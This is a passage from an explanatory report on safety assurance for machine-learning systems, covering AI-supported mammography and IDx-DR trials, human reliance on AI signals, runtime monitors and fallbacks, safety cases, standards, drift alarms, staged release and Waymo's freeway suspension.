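The reading workload fell by 44%, as it had in the interim results for the first 80,000 women. The number of consensus meetings, in which two radiologists discuss a difficult case, hardly changed, so the work did not simply move to a later stage.

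Interval cancers are cancers that screening did not find and that doctors diagnosed before the next screening, or within two years of the last one. They were 12% less common in the AI group, but the difference was not statistically significant, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% fewer to 18% more. The researchers had decided in advance to accept up to 20% more, given the saving in work. The trial therefore shows that AI-supported reading is not much worse on this measure, but not that it is better.

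Sensitivity is the share of all screen-detected and interval cancers that screening found. The improvement was significant, but AI-supported screening found 76 more cancers, while the rates imply only about 11 fewer interval cancers (82 versus 93). Chance may explain part of the gap. Some of the extra cancers might otherwise have appeared only after the follow-up ended, or never have caused symptoms. Reassuringly, Hernström and colleagues found no increase in low-grade in situ cancers, a type that may never cause harm.

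### What a trial of the whole workflow can justify

The researchers compared two complete procedures by what happened to the women, so they did not have to show that the risk score was calibrated or that radiologists used it rationally. They also did not have to multiply a detection rate by a reviewer's success rate. The result already reflects any tendency of the software and the radiologists to miss the same cancers.

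In *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues describe a plan under which the trial could have ended early if the AI group's detection rate had fallen to 3 cancers per 1,000 women. The interim rate was 6.1, compared with 5.1 under standard reading.

The software failed to analyse 342 examinations in the AI group. Those women had standard double reading instead, and the researchers still counted them in the AI group. The results therefore include both the software's failures and the fallback.

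Because the trial tested these features together, it can't show how much of the benefit came from letting radiologists see the scores, from the marks or from the choice of who got a second reader. Lång and colleagues deliberately showed the scores because they expected a low score to discourage needless recalls and a high one to encourage closer attention. All the mammograms were read at one centre, mostly by experienced radiologists, and the trial used one brand of mammography machine and one version of the software. Lång and colleagues plan to rerun stored mammograms through later versions, which can show how the scores change but not how radiologists would respond to them.

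Other workflows have given different results. A 2026 meta-analysis, *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, lists three prospective studies. Detection rose by 29% in MASAI, by 14% in a Korean study in which AI supported a single reader, and by 4% when AI replaced one of two radiologists. The meta-analysis calculates a pooled figure but advises against using it, because the studies addressed different questions.

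The score alone would make a weaker argument. In *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway*, a retrospective study of 1,254 cancers, 93% of the cancers found at screening got the top score on a similar ten-point scale. Only 40% of the interval cancers did, which lowers the figure for all cancers to 80%. A maker who tested the score only on cancers that radiologists had found at screening would overstate its detection rate.

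### Counting the patients a system declines to grade

IDx-DR checks images for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness, without a doctor reading them. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) describes a manufacturer-funded trial of the system on patients at ten American clinics. Clinic staff with four hours of training took the photographs. If the software rejected the image quality, they tried up to three times, then dilated the patient's pupils and tried up to three more times. If that failed too, the final output was "insufficient quality", a form of abstention.

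Experts at a reading centre graded 852 patients from better photographs. IDx-DR gave a result for 819 and no result for the other 33, 10 of whom had the disease. The main analysis left out those 33 patients and reported the share with a result, 96.1%, separately. The table shows how the results change when those 33 are counted in other ways.

| Treatment of the 33 declined patients | Sensitivity | Specificity |
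|---|---|---|
| Left out | 173/198 = 87.4% | 556/621 = 89.5% |
| Counted as wrong answers | 173/208 = 83.2% | 556/644 = 86.3% |
| Counted as referrals, and all of them see a specialist | 183/208 = 88.0% | 556/644 = 86.3% |

The second method would put the system's sensitivity below the 85% target, but the system would still pass the formal statistical test, which only had to rule out 75%. The third method follows the approved instructions. The decision summary from the FDA, the American regulator, appears in Innolitics' *IDx-DR*. It says that a patient with no result should always be retested or referred to an eye specialist, and warns that the patient may have sight-threatening retinopathy.

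The correct row depends on whether the patients see a specialist. Abràmoff and colleagues note that fewer than half of people with diabetes keep to the recommended schedule of eye examinations. If only half of the 10 diseased patients saw a specialist, the sensitivity of the whole process would be 178/208, or 85.6%.

The effect is modest here because the system declined so few people. But leaving out abstentions lets a maker raise the reported sensitivity without finding any more disease. Among the patients it graded, IDx-DR found 173 with disease and missed 25. If it had declined to grade 15 of those 25, its reported sensitivity would have risen to 173/183, or 94.5%.

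Abràmoff and colleagues also give a worst-case sensitivity of 80.7%. That figure concerns 40 other patients who had no grade from the reading centre, so it can't be used to answer the question about abstentions.

Abstentions were much more common in a German diabetes hospital. Hunfeld, Tayar and colleagues (2026), in *Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR*, allowed neither dilation nor retakes after the software had rejected an image, to imitate a busy clinic. Of 875 patients, staff could not photograph 92, and the software declined another 228. Only 63.4% got a result. The system's grade matched the specialist's exactly in 54.2% of graded patients, but in only 34.2% when the ungraded ones counted too. (Exact agreement on four grades is a stricter test than the yes-or-no question in the American trial.)

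The ungraded patients were on average about 15 years older than the graded ones, and cataracts and small pupils made grading more likely to fail. An eye specialist visits the hospital once a week. If the hospital had planned for 4% of patients to go ungraded, as in the American trial, the specialist would have had to see about nine times as many ungraded patients as expected.

A reviewer also needs better information than the model had. IDx-DR graded 26 of the German patients too mildly. In 88.5% of these cases, a specialist who looked at the same photographs also graded the disease as milder than a full examination through dilated pupils showed, probably because some of the damage lay outside the picture. A specialist reviewing only the photographs would therefore have repeated most of the errors.

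### Whether people use the signals well

A reviewer with time and information can still respond badly to the signal. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines *over-reliance* as accepting wrong advice and *under-reliance* as rejecting correct advice. Confidence scores should reduce both if people check the doubtful outputs and accept the rest. Recent experiments give limited support for this.

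In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), people answered questions together with AI systems and could switch to the AI's answer. The AI's confidence did not strongly predict whether they switched, but explanations that pointed to specific evidence in the question increased appropriate switching by 12%. The paper also cites earlier medical research in which adding confidence scores to AI assistance made diagnoses more accurate, so the result may depend on the task and the users.

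*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found that explaining the AI's uncertainty changed neither people's confidence in their decisions nor how much they said they relied on the AI. People felt more confident when the AI's certainty was high, but only by 0.2 to 0.4 points on a seven-point scale.

People's confidence in their own answers may matter more. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) looked at 206 cases in which a participant's first answer differed from the AI's. Each extra point of confidence on a five-point scale cut the odds of adopting the AI's answer by about 42%, after allowing for whether either answer was right. This was an exploratory analysis of 27 people, but it suggests that reviewers who are confident and wrong may be less likely to accept a correct answer from the AI.

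The results for prediction sets are more encouraging. *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (2024) compared conformal sets with fixed-length lists that contained the right answer equally often. People were moderately more accurate with the conformal sets on all three tasks. Conformal sets are shorter on average, and their length shows how uncertain the model is, but the experiment can't separate the effects of these two advantages. It also measured accuracy on ordinary classification tasks, so it doesn't show that a tired specialist would benefit similarly.

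An increase in appropriate reliance can be misleading. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) gave people more detailed advice and explanations, though not confidence scores. The share of decisions in which they accepted correct advice or rejected wrong advice rose from 61.8% to 66.9%. It rose because they accepted more advice, both right and wrong, and the AI was right 75% of the time. They had not become better at telling right advice from wrong.

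Across all conditions, participants rejected 28% of correct advice and accepted 61% of wrong advice. Someone who accepted all the advice would have scored 75%. Testers should therefore report acceptance of right and wrong outputs separately.

### Errors without a flag

A missing flag can also change how doctors behave. In the clinic example with a 10% abstention rate, 100 of the model's 300 errors go out without a flag. Suppose the doctors who receive the results would normally notice 40% of errors themselves. Without any flags, they would catch 120 errors and leave 180. With flags and equally careful doctors, 60 unflagged errors and 50 reviewer errors remain, 110 in total. But if the doctors come to treat unflagged results as safe and notice only 10% of the errors in them, the total is 140. Flagging then leaves 40 fewer errors instead of the expected 70, a loss of more than two-fifths of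 the benefit, even though the monitor works as it did in testing.

Mammography shows why this is hard to detect. Radiologists found one cancer in about 5,000 of the interim trial's examinations with scores of 1 to 7, so a radiologist who reads such examinations less carefully will rarely see any consequence. Yet in the Norwegian study, 36% of interval cancers had scores in that range, though many may not have been visible on the mammogram.

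The Swedish radiologists often overrode the software. They were told to recall all women with about the top 1% of risk scores, except for obvious false alarms, but in the interim results they recalled only 189 of 490. Of those 189, 136 had cancer. Recalling the other 301 would have increased total recalls by 35%.

This may change with experience. Lång and colleagues warn that good trial results could lead to over-reliance over time. Hernström and colleagues suggest that growing familiarity and trust may help explain why the increase in detected cancers rose from 20% in the interim results to 29% in the full trial. Greater trust may have helped here, but it would do harm if a later version of the software were less reliable. Programmes can check for this after release by having a second radiologist read a random sample of low-scoring examinations.

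### When the fallback has only seconds

A clinician who receives a flagged scan can usually wait a day, order another test or ask a colleague, but a driver has to act immediately on what they can see.

Suppose a car is travelling at 50 km/h, or 13.9 metres per second, when its detector flags a doubtful image 40 metres before a junction. Hard braking at 7 m/s² takes about 14 metres. The remaining 26 metres give the driver 1.9 seconds to notice the warning, look up, understand the problem and press the brake. An attentive driver might manage it, but one who has been reading a message probably won't. At 80 km/h, the car needs about 35 metres to stop, which leaves 0.2 seconds, too little time for anyone to respond.

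Pilots at cruising altitude usually have longer to respond, but more time doesn't help if they misunderstand the situation. In 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors on Air France flight 447, and the autopilot disconnected because the readings no longer agreed. The crew had more than four minutes before the aircraft hit the Atlantic. They put the aircraft into a stall, apparently never recognised the stall, and all 228 people on board died. The disconnection was a correct response to unreliable data, but the crew had to work out what was wrong from confusing instruments and warnings.

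| | Clinician | Driver | Pilot at altitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical time to act | Hours to weeks | Seconds | Seconds to minutes |
| New information available | Another test or examination | A direct look at the road | Other instruments |
| Main limit on capacity | Number of cases | Attention at that moment | Workload in an emergency |
| If nobody responds | The patient waits | The car keeps moving | The aircraft may leave controlled flight |

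The last row matters most for design. A delayed scan can stay in a queue, although the patient may get worse, but a car needs a fallback that works without the driver. In the example above, the car could start slowing and ask the driver to take over as soon as it raises the flag. Slowing gives the driver more time to respond, and if the driver doesn't, the car can stop by itself.

Testers can measure h for a handover by staging alarms in a simulator or on a test track, at moments the driver doesn't expect. They should count a response as a success only if the car reaches a safe state in time. By the zero-failure rule, they need about 300 staged alarms without a failure to claim with 95% confidence that at least 99% of handovers succeed. The drivers should differ from one alarm to the next, because 300 successful responses from one alert driver are weak evidence about other drivers. Even then,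 people in a test know that something is likely to happen, so they will probably respond better than they would on a quiet road after months without an alarm.

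## Writing, reviewing and maintaining the safety argument

Before release, the makers have a miss rate, a detection rate, a fallback success rate and several expert estimates. A reviewer who took no part in the work then has to decide whether these figures justify using the system. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) divides a safety argument into claims, which are true-or-false statements about the system, evidence such as test results, and the reasoning that connects the two. A test result can be correct and still not support the claim it is cited for, so the reviewer has to check the reasoning as well as the numbers.

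### A claim structure for the stop-sign detector

The top claim is that the detector is acceptably safe on public streets in Germany. Kläs and colleagues support it with two separate branches, one showing that the detector meets its numerical target and the other that the makers have reduced the risk as far as reasonably practicable.

Both branches are needed because a system can satisfy one and fail the other. A detector that misses one sign in 200 may be the best anyone can build, but its miss rate of 0.005 is still well above a target of 0.002. Conversely, a device that only warns a human driver may have a target so easy that it passes even though a cheap change would halve its misses.

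The numerical branch needs a claim for every way a stop sign can lead to harm. The table shows a budget for a hypothetical detector tested on 100,000 signs. The budget extends the earlier calculation by allowing for a fallback that fails in at most 10% of alarms.

| Route to harm | Evidence | Upper estimate |
|---|---|---|
| The detector misses a sign without a warning | 35 silent misses in the test | 0.00063 |
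| The monitor flags a miss, but the fallback fails | 20 flagged misses in the test, and staged alarms | 0.00004 |
| The car is outside its conditions, and the software doesn't notice | Fleet data and the GPS check | 0.00025 |
| The software notices, but the fallback fails | The same data, and staged alarms | 0.00002 |
| A wrong label hides a miss from the testers | A review of the labels | 0.00100 |
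| Total | | 0.0019 |

The detector barely passes, and about half of the total comes from the labels. The makers would gain more from a larger label review than from a better detector. This is hard to see until all the routes are in one table. As before, the 0.9999 confidence level applies only to the test counts, not to the total.

The other branch is a record of decisions. Suppose the makers doubled their winter training images for €200,000, and misses on their validation images fell from 90 to 60. Doubling the images again would cost €400,000 and, judging by a trial, remove two more misses. That would raise the cost per miss removed from about €6,700 to €200,000, so they stop and write down why. They should also list the measures they rejected, because otherwise a reviewer can't tell whether they overlooked a cheap one.

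Kläs and colleagues use evidence from building and tuning the model only in this branch. That evidence shows effort, but it isn't a fair test because the developers looked at those images while making their choices. The other branch needs a number, which evidence of effort can't replace. Kläs and colleagues report that in most real projects, reducing data errors to a negligible level would cost far more than is reasonable. The remaining errors therefore need their own row in the budget.

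### A claim and a defeater for every runtime signal

A *defeater* is a reason that, if true, would invalidate the inference from the evidence to the claim. Writing defeaters down gives the reviewer something specific to investigate. The table lists defeaters for five signals in the car, mostly with figures from the earlier examples.

| Signal | Claim | Evidence | Assumption | Possible defeater |
|---|---|---|---|---|
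| Abstention on low confidence scores | It flags at least 30% of misses | 85 of 200 misses flagged in a fresh test | Misses in use have the same causes as misses in the test | Low sun causes misses that score 0.99 |
| Uncertainty wrapper | In dry, bright, sharp conditions, at most 0.9% of outputs are wrong | 6 errors in 2,000 fresh images | The rain, light and blur readings are correct | Stickers on signs, which no quality factor measures |
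| GPS check | It recognises at least 99% of driving abroad | Recorded border crossings | The receiver has a signal | Someone transmits a false position |
| Novelty flag | It catches some conditions that nobody foresaw (no number) | False alarm rate, and tests on named changes such as fog | The car can tolerate the false alarms | A new sign has the same internal features as a familiar one |
| Frozen-camera check | It detects every frozen image within 0.2 seconds | Code verification and deliberately injected faults | A frozen camera repeats exactly the same image | Compression makes the repeated images differ slightly |

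A defeater needs an answer, which can be more evidence, a narrower claim or an allowance in the budget. For low sun, the makers could measure the monitor's detection rate separately on images taken towards the sun. If the monitor catches only 5% of the detector's misses in those images, they can claim 5% for those conditions, or stop the car from relying on the detector when the sun is low and ahead.

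A miss flagged by two signals counts only once. The simplest way to ensure this is to make one numerical claim for all the signals together, based on the misses that none of them flagged, and to use the separate rows to explain why that number should hold in use.

### Model, checker and fallback

In many critical systems, a model proposes an action, a checker permits or rejects it, and a fallback takes over after a rejection. If the checker, the fallback and the switch between them work, the system stays safe even when the model is wrong, so engineers can focus their strictest verification on those three parts.

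The switch to the fallback is easy to get wrong. If the car keeps driving until the checker reports a problem, a crashed checker looks the same as one that has found no problem. A safer design requires the checker to keep renewing the car's permission to drive, say every tenth of a second, and starts the fallback when a renewal fails to arrive.

A simple checker can earn far more credit than a learned one, for a reason that Littlewood and Rushby set out in 2012. Let f be the probability that the model fails on a given input, and q the probability that the checker contains any fault that could let such a failure through. If the checker has no such fault, it catches every failure. Both can therefore fail together only if the checker is faulty, which gives

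probability that both fail ≤ f × q

The multiplication is valid because whether the checker contains a fault doesn't depend on which input arrives next. It remains valid even if inputs that are hard for the model are also hard for the checker, which is the problem that invalidates most claims of independence.

Suppose the camera freezes in one of every 50,000 encounters with a sign, and after verification the assessor still sees a 2% chance that the frozen-camera check has a fault. The chance that the camera freezes and the check misses it is then at most 0.00002 × 0.02, or 4 in 10 million, per encounter. To show a detection rate of at least 98% by counting, testers would have to run the check on about 150 frozen images and see it catch all of them, and even that would give only 95% confidence.

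Because every car runs the same software, the 2% is the chance that the whole fleet has a faulty check. The assessor also has to justify this figure, as they would the prior in conservative Bayesian inference.

A learned checker gets nothing from this formula, because nobody can be even moderately confident that a neural network has no faults. It earns only the detection rate that testers measure with the current model. But a conventional checker doesn't automatically earn more. The lidar monitor that Terrosi and colleagues simulated was conventional software, and it still failed to prevent at least a quarter of crashes in most of their tests. A simple checker deserves the larger credit when four conditions hold:

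- engineers can state exactly what it must detect;
- the program is small enough to verify against that statement;
- it doesn't take its inputs from the model it checks;
- an alarm leaves the fallback enough time.

A frozen-camera check can meet all four. A check for stop signs that the detector missed fails the first, because nobody can specify in ordinary code what a stop sign looks like in every image.

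### Three positions on runtime credit

Kläs and colleagues want the safety calculation to include measured runtime detection as a number. Otherwise, they argue, a useful system may fail its target on test results alone, and makers who describe the monitor only in words can't say how much it helps. The same calculation must also include unfavourable terms, such as wrong labels and driving outside the approved conditions.

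In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) start from the view that testing is not enough and that engineers must also know how a system works, how it fails and why it has the properties that safety requires. Nobody knows this about a large neural network, so Bloomfield and Rushby treat it as an untrusted black box that something outside it must check. They call this "safe use of AI", as opposed to "safe AI", and consider it intrinsically difficult to make the model itself trustworthy.

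In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) acknowledge that this position is limited because a guard often has to perceive the world too, and so may need machine learning of its own. For those cases they recommend diversity and several layers of defence. It helps that some outputs are easier to check than to produce. A conventional program can't plan a good route through traffic, but it can check that a proposed route stays on the road and leaves room to brake.

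Bloomfield and Rushby also want AI-based checkers to be "demonstrably more reliable" than the systems they monitor. The stop-sign monitor, which catches perhaps 30% of misses, would hardly meet that standard. But if testers measured that rate on the current detector's own misses, the monitor's warnings are informative, and ignoring them makes the estimate less accurate. The stricter standard makes sense when the argument depends on the checker to contain an otherwise unacceptable model, because a checker known to let through 70% of misses can't do that.

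Burton and Herd, in *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning*, are concerned with what a number leaves out. They adapt a hierarchy from the economist Sheila Dow, in which doubts become harder to quantify at each level. Applied to the stop-sign test, it looks like this:

- **Chance.** Another 100,000 images would give a different number of misses. The binomial formula covers this.
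- **Relevance of the evidence.** The images may not represent German streets. Comparing them with fleet data helps, but no formula gives the remaining doubt.
- **Understanding of the problem.** The makers may not have thought of every kind of stop sign or every cause of a miss. Here only qualitative judgement is possible.

Burton and Herd therefore conclude that a safety argument needs qualitative reasoning as well as numbers. They also warn against trying to solve the problem by giving every claim a confidence value and combining the values, because the values are subjective.

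They apply this method to out-of-distribution flags. Engineers have to define what counts as unfamiliar, which is hard if they can't fully define what is familiar. Engineers also have to show that the detector works, although real examples of unfamiliar inputs are rare, and that such inputs cause a meaningful share of the errors. If they don't, even a perfect detector would do little for safety. A maker who reports only a good AUROC has partly shown that the detector works but hasn't addressed the other two requirements.

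One of their remedies is to change the requirement. A pedestrian detector depends on a definition of "pedestrian" that will never be complete, so they suggest requiring the car to detect all obstacles, human or not. For stop signs, a similar requirement would be that the car slows down at every junction where the map doesn't confirm that the car has priority. The car would lose some time, but a missed sign would matter much less.

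These positions conflict less than they seem to. For the stop-sign detector, the calculation by Kläs and colleagues is the right way to find the total, and the defeaters in the earlier table show what that calculation assumes. Where the total is too high, or an attacker could make the measured rates irrelevant, a simple external check or a restriction on use is a better remedy than another learned monitor. The positions still disagree on how much risk a learned monitor may be relied on to control when nothing simpler is available, and no source here gives a general answer.

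### What standards and the law require

Several documents tell makers to provide both kinds of evidence, but none gives a general formula for combining the two or a failure rate that suits every system.

| Document | Test performance | Runtime monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| AMLAS, the University of York's guidance on machine learning in autonomous systems (2021) | Verify the model against its safety requirements, with data kept from its developers | Monitor for erroneous inputs and outputs and for broken assumptions, and take account of the model's uncertainty |
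| ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for AI in road vehicles (2024) | Derive safety requirements for the AI system, test against them and support the result with an assurance argument | Plan measures for operation, including the use of field data to check that the argument still holds |
| UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products | Support each claim in a safety case with evidence; the standard sets no universal pass mark | Track *safety performance indicators*, measurements with thresholds that show when a claim may be false |
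| European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), concept paper on machine learning, issue 2 (2024) | Evaluate the trained model on a separate test dataset | Monitor whether inputs stay within the operating conditions and outputs within performance limits, and tell users about deviations |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and declare it, with the metrics used, in the instructions | Perform consistently throughout the system's life; backup or fail-safe plans are one way to achieve robustness |

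AMLAS is guidance, so nobody has to follow it unless a customer or regulator requires it. Kläs and colleagues note that it treats testing and runtime uncertainty as separate activities and doesn't explain how they jointly meet a numerical target. UL 4600's indicators are particularly useful for maintaining the argument, because each alarm is tied to a specific claim. If the argument is based on the assumption that one encounter in 2,000 falls outside the operating conditions, the indicator is the share of such encounters in fleet data, and the threshold is 0.0005.

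EASA's paper covers applications that assist people or work in a team with them. In late 2025 the agency began consulting on more formal specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation.

Article 15 applies to systems that the Act classes as high-risk. It also requires protection against attacks such as adversarial examples and manipulated training data. It does not explicitly require makers to attach a confidence score to each output, and they could comply in other ways. Separate articles cover human oversight and monitoring after sale.

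These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the postponed dates as December 2, 2027 for uses that the Act lists directly, such as recruitment, and August 2, 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws. The Act leaves cars to vehicle-approval law, and future rules under that law must take requirements such as Article 15 into account. The makers of a stop-sign detector should therefore look first to vehicle regulation.

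### Alarms for drift

After release, conditions change and the safety argument becomes outdated. Comparing predictions with true labels is the most direct way to tell whether errors have increased, but labels arrive late, so makers also need quick checks that work without them.

SafeML, which Aslansefat and colleagues proposed in 2020, compares a batch of recent inputs with the data used to build the model. One of its measures is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, D. For an image feature such as brightness, it compares the shares of old and new images that fall below each value. D is the largest gap between the two shares. If 40% of the old images and 52% of the new ones fall below some brightness, D is at least 0.12.

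With 10,000 old images and 500 new ones, D exceeds 0.075 only about 1% of the time when nothing has changed, so a D of 0.12 would set off an alarm. This assumes the images are independent, which 500 frames from one street are not, so the software should take perhaps one image per trip. With 50,000 new images, however, the limit falls to 0.018, and the test will flag changes too small to matter.

A batch test can't show whether a particular image is safe to act on, and an alarm doesn't show that errors have risen. Kläs and colleagues name SafeML as a way to detect use outside the approved conditions, but they give numerical credit only to simple checks of this kind, such as GPS, and not to advanced detectors. SafeML is still useful for deciding when to collect labels.

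The abstention rate is even easier to monitor. Suppose a fleet sends 400 independent images a day to a sign reader that normally abstains on 20% of them. Chance alone gives the daily rate a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. An alarm set at 26%, three standard deviations above normal, would go off by mistake about once every two years. But if the true rate rose to 22%, the alarm would take about 40 days on average to go off.

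A running total finds small changes sooner. Each day, the software adds the amount by which the rate exceeds 21%, which is halfway between the normal rate and the higher rate it is meant to detect. If the total falls below zero, it resets to zero. The alarm goes off when the total passes 10.

| Day | Abstention rate | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23% | 2 |
| 2 | 22% | 3 |
| 3 | 20% | 2 |
| 4 | 25% | 6 |
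| 5 | 23% | 8 |
| 6 | 21% | 8 |
| 7 | 24% | 11 (alarm) |

No single day came near 26%. On average, this method detects a rise to 22% in about 10 days, with false alarms about as rare as before.

Real fleets vary more than this, because a rainy day affects every car at once. If the true daily standard deviation is 4 points, the simple 26% alarm goes off by mistake about twice a month, and engineers will soon ignore it. They should set the limits from past records, or compare rainy days with other rainy days. They also need a second running total for falls in the abstention rate, because a fall can mean the reader has become overconfident, even though it looks like an improvement.

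### Waiting for labels

In the earlier example of a new camera lens, the number of accepted errors rose from 40 to 300 a month. Suppose the makers draw a sample at the end of each month and labelling takes three weeks. If the lens changes on the first day of a month, they discover the increase after about 51 days, when the reader has made about 510 errors. With weekly samples of the same size, labelled within a week, they would probably discover it after two weeks and 140 errors, but they would need more than four times as many labels.

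Makers should decide beforehand what to do while they wait for labels. One cautious rule is to treat the affected conditions as untested as soon as a drift alarm goes off. If the alarm comes from cars with the new lens, those cars stop relying on the sign reader until the labels arrive.

Labels that come only from normal use cannot replace a random sample. When the system misses a road sign, a driver who sees the sign and brakes may create a record of the miss, but there will be no record if the driver overlooks it too. The records will therefore contain mainly the misses that people notice, which are the least likely to end in a crash.

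### Updates and staged release

An update invalidates some evidence and leaves the rest intact. Makers can prepare for this by recording which claims depend on which component.

| Change | Evidence that no longer applies | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained detector | Miss rate, detection rate, wrapper bounds and thresholds | A test of the detector and monitor together on fresh signs |
| Retrained monitor, same detector | Detection rate and false alarm rate | A run on the detector's known misses, if the monitor did not train on them, and on ordinary images |
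| New camera | Every result that depends on images | Tests with images from the new camera |
| New warning sound | The fallback's success rate | Staged alarms with drivers who have not taken part before |
| Wider operating conditions | None for the old conditions | A separate test in the new conditions |

Burton and Herd add that when an update improves one property, makers should show that it has not made another unacceptably worse. If new evidence contradicts the old safety argument, they say, makers may have to restrict the system or withdraw it until they have a new argument.

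Lee and colleagues point out that many applications use a language model that another company can change without notice, so the version in use may no longer be the one that passed the assessment. A contract that fixes the version is the best protection. Without one, the application's makers can run the same few hundred test inputs every day and look for changes in the answers. This can reveal a change but can't show that the new version is safe.

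Releasing a system in stages limits the harm if its safety argument is wrong. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a form of this called "bootstrapping", in which confidence gained before release justifies a limited period of use, and safe experience in that period helps to justify the next.

The zero-failure rule shows how fast the stages can grow. After N trips without an accident, the upper bound on the accident rate is about 3/N at 95% confidence. If the next stage has M trips, the expected number of accidents at that bound is 3M/N. Keeping this to 0.3 or less limits M to a tenth of N. A maker with 300,000 accident-free trips can add 30,000, then 33,000, and would need 25 such stages to reach 3 million in total. Accepting one expected accident per stage at the bound would cut this to about eight or nine stages.

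A jump from a hundred cars to ten thousand therefore needs support from something other than the accident record. The calculation also assumes that neither the software nor the conditions change between stages. If the next stage adds night driving, the daytime trips don't count towards N for driving at night.

### Waymo's freeway suspension

On November 11, 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (Technopolis News, 2026) reports that three cars had entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The department called the repeated entries an imminent hazard to public safety, because people and equipment are at work there. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* also mentions a widely shared video of a Waymo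 car trying to pass a police traffic break.

The order covers only California, but Waymo paused freeway rides in all five areas where it had offered them: the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). Its cars continued to drive on ordinary streets.

Waymo had also reported 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. That figure is compatible with the incidents, partly because the comparison left out freeways. Even if it had included them, an average could have hidden the problem. Suppose one freeway trip in 2,000 meets a new closure, and the car wrongly enters one closure in ten. The one-in-ten rate is the relevant figure for a road worker behind the cones, but it amounts to only one entry in 20,000 freeway trips, and most entries will not injure anyone. According to Fortune's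 *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026), Waymo said that no collisions or injuries resulted from the incidents, so they would not have counted toward an injury-crash rate.

A safety argument for freeway driving therefore needs a separate claim about closures, with its own evidence. Testers can gather that evidence by building closures on a track. If the car wrongly entered none of about 300 varied closures, they could conclude with 95% confidence that it enters at most 1% of closures like those.

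It is also hard to prove that a fix has worked. Similar incidents had led to an earlier restriction and corrective steps in May, but cars kept entering closures. If a car wrongly enters one closure in ten, it has a 35% chance of handling the next ten correctly even if the fix did nothing. It would have to handle 29 in a row correctly to bring that chance below 5%, or 299 if it wrongly enters one in a hundred. The department says its restriction will remain until Waymo shows that its corrective action is effective, but a few weeks without an incident may include too few closures to show that.

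### Questions for a reviewer

A reviewer can reject an argument if the evidence doesn't support the claim, without proving that the system is dangerous. A "yes" to an earlier question doesn't make up for a "no" to a later one.

| Question | Reason to reject the argument |
|---|---|
| Does the claim name the dangerous failure, the population of uses and the tolerable rate? | No test can support a claim that doesn't say what it counts. |
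| Do the test cases match the operational profile, and were they new to the developers? | The upper bound describes some other population, or cases that the developers had already tuned the system to handle. |
| Are there separate results for rare conditions with severe consequences? | A good average may hide frequent failures in fog, at night or at a road closure. |
| Did testers measure the detection rate on the current model's own failures? | The monitor may miss the failures that remain after an update. |
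| Does every caught failure count only once? | The argument subtracts protection that the failure rate already includes, or that another signal provides. |
| Does the argument give numerical credit for detecting "anything unusual"? | Nobody has a representative sample of the unusual, so the number has no basis. |
| Has someone tested the fallback with realistic timing and workload? | A flagged failure can still cause harm. |
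| What are the false alarm rate and the answer rate? | The system may be safe only because it hardly ever operates, or because it passes its hardest cases to people who can't handle them. |
| Could someone cause the failure on purpose? | Rates from ordinary inputs say nothing about inputs that an attacker chooses. |
| Which numbers come from expert judgement, and does the conclusion survive if they are several times worse? | The result depends on a guess, whatever the confidence level of the test. |
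| Does each important claim have a defeater and an answer to it? | The makers have looked only for evidence in their favour. |
| Who receives a drift alarm, and can that person restrict the system the same day? | The system could keep running after its evidence has lapsed. |
| Is the version under review the version that will run? | The evidence belongs to a different system. |
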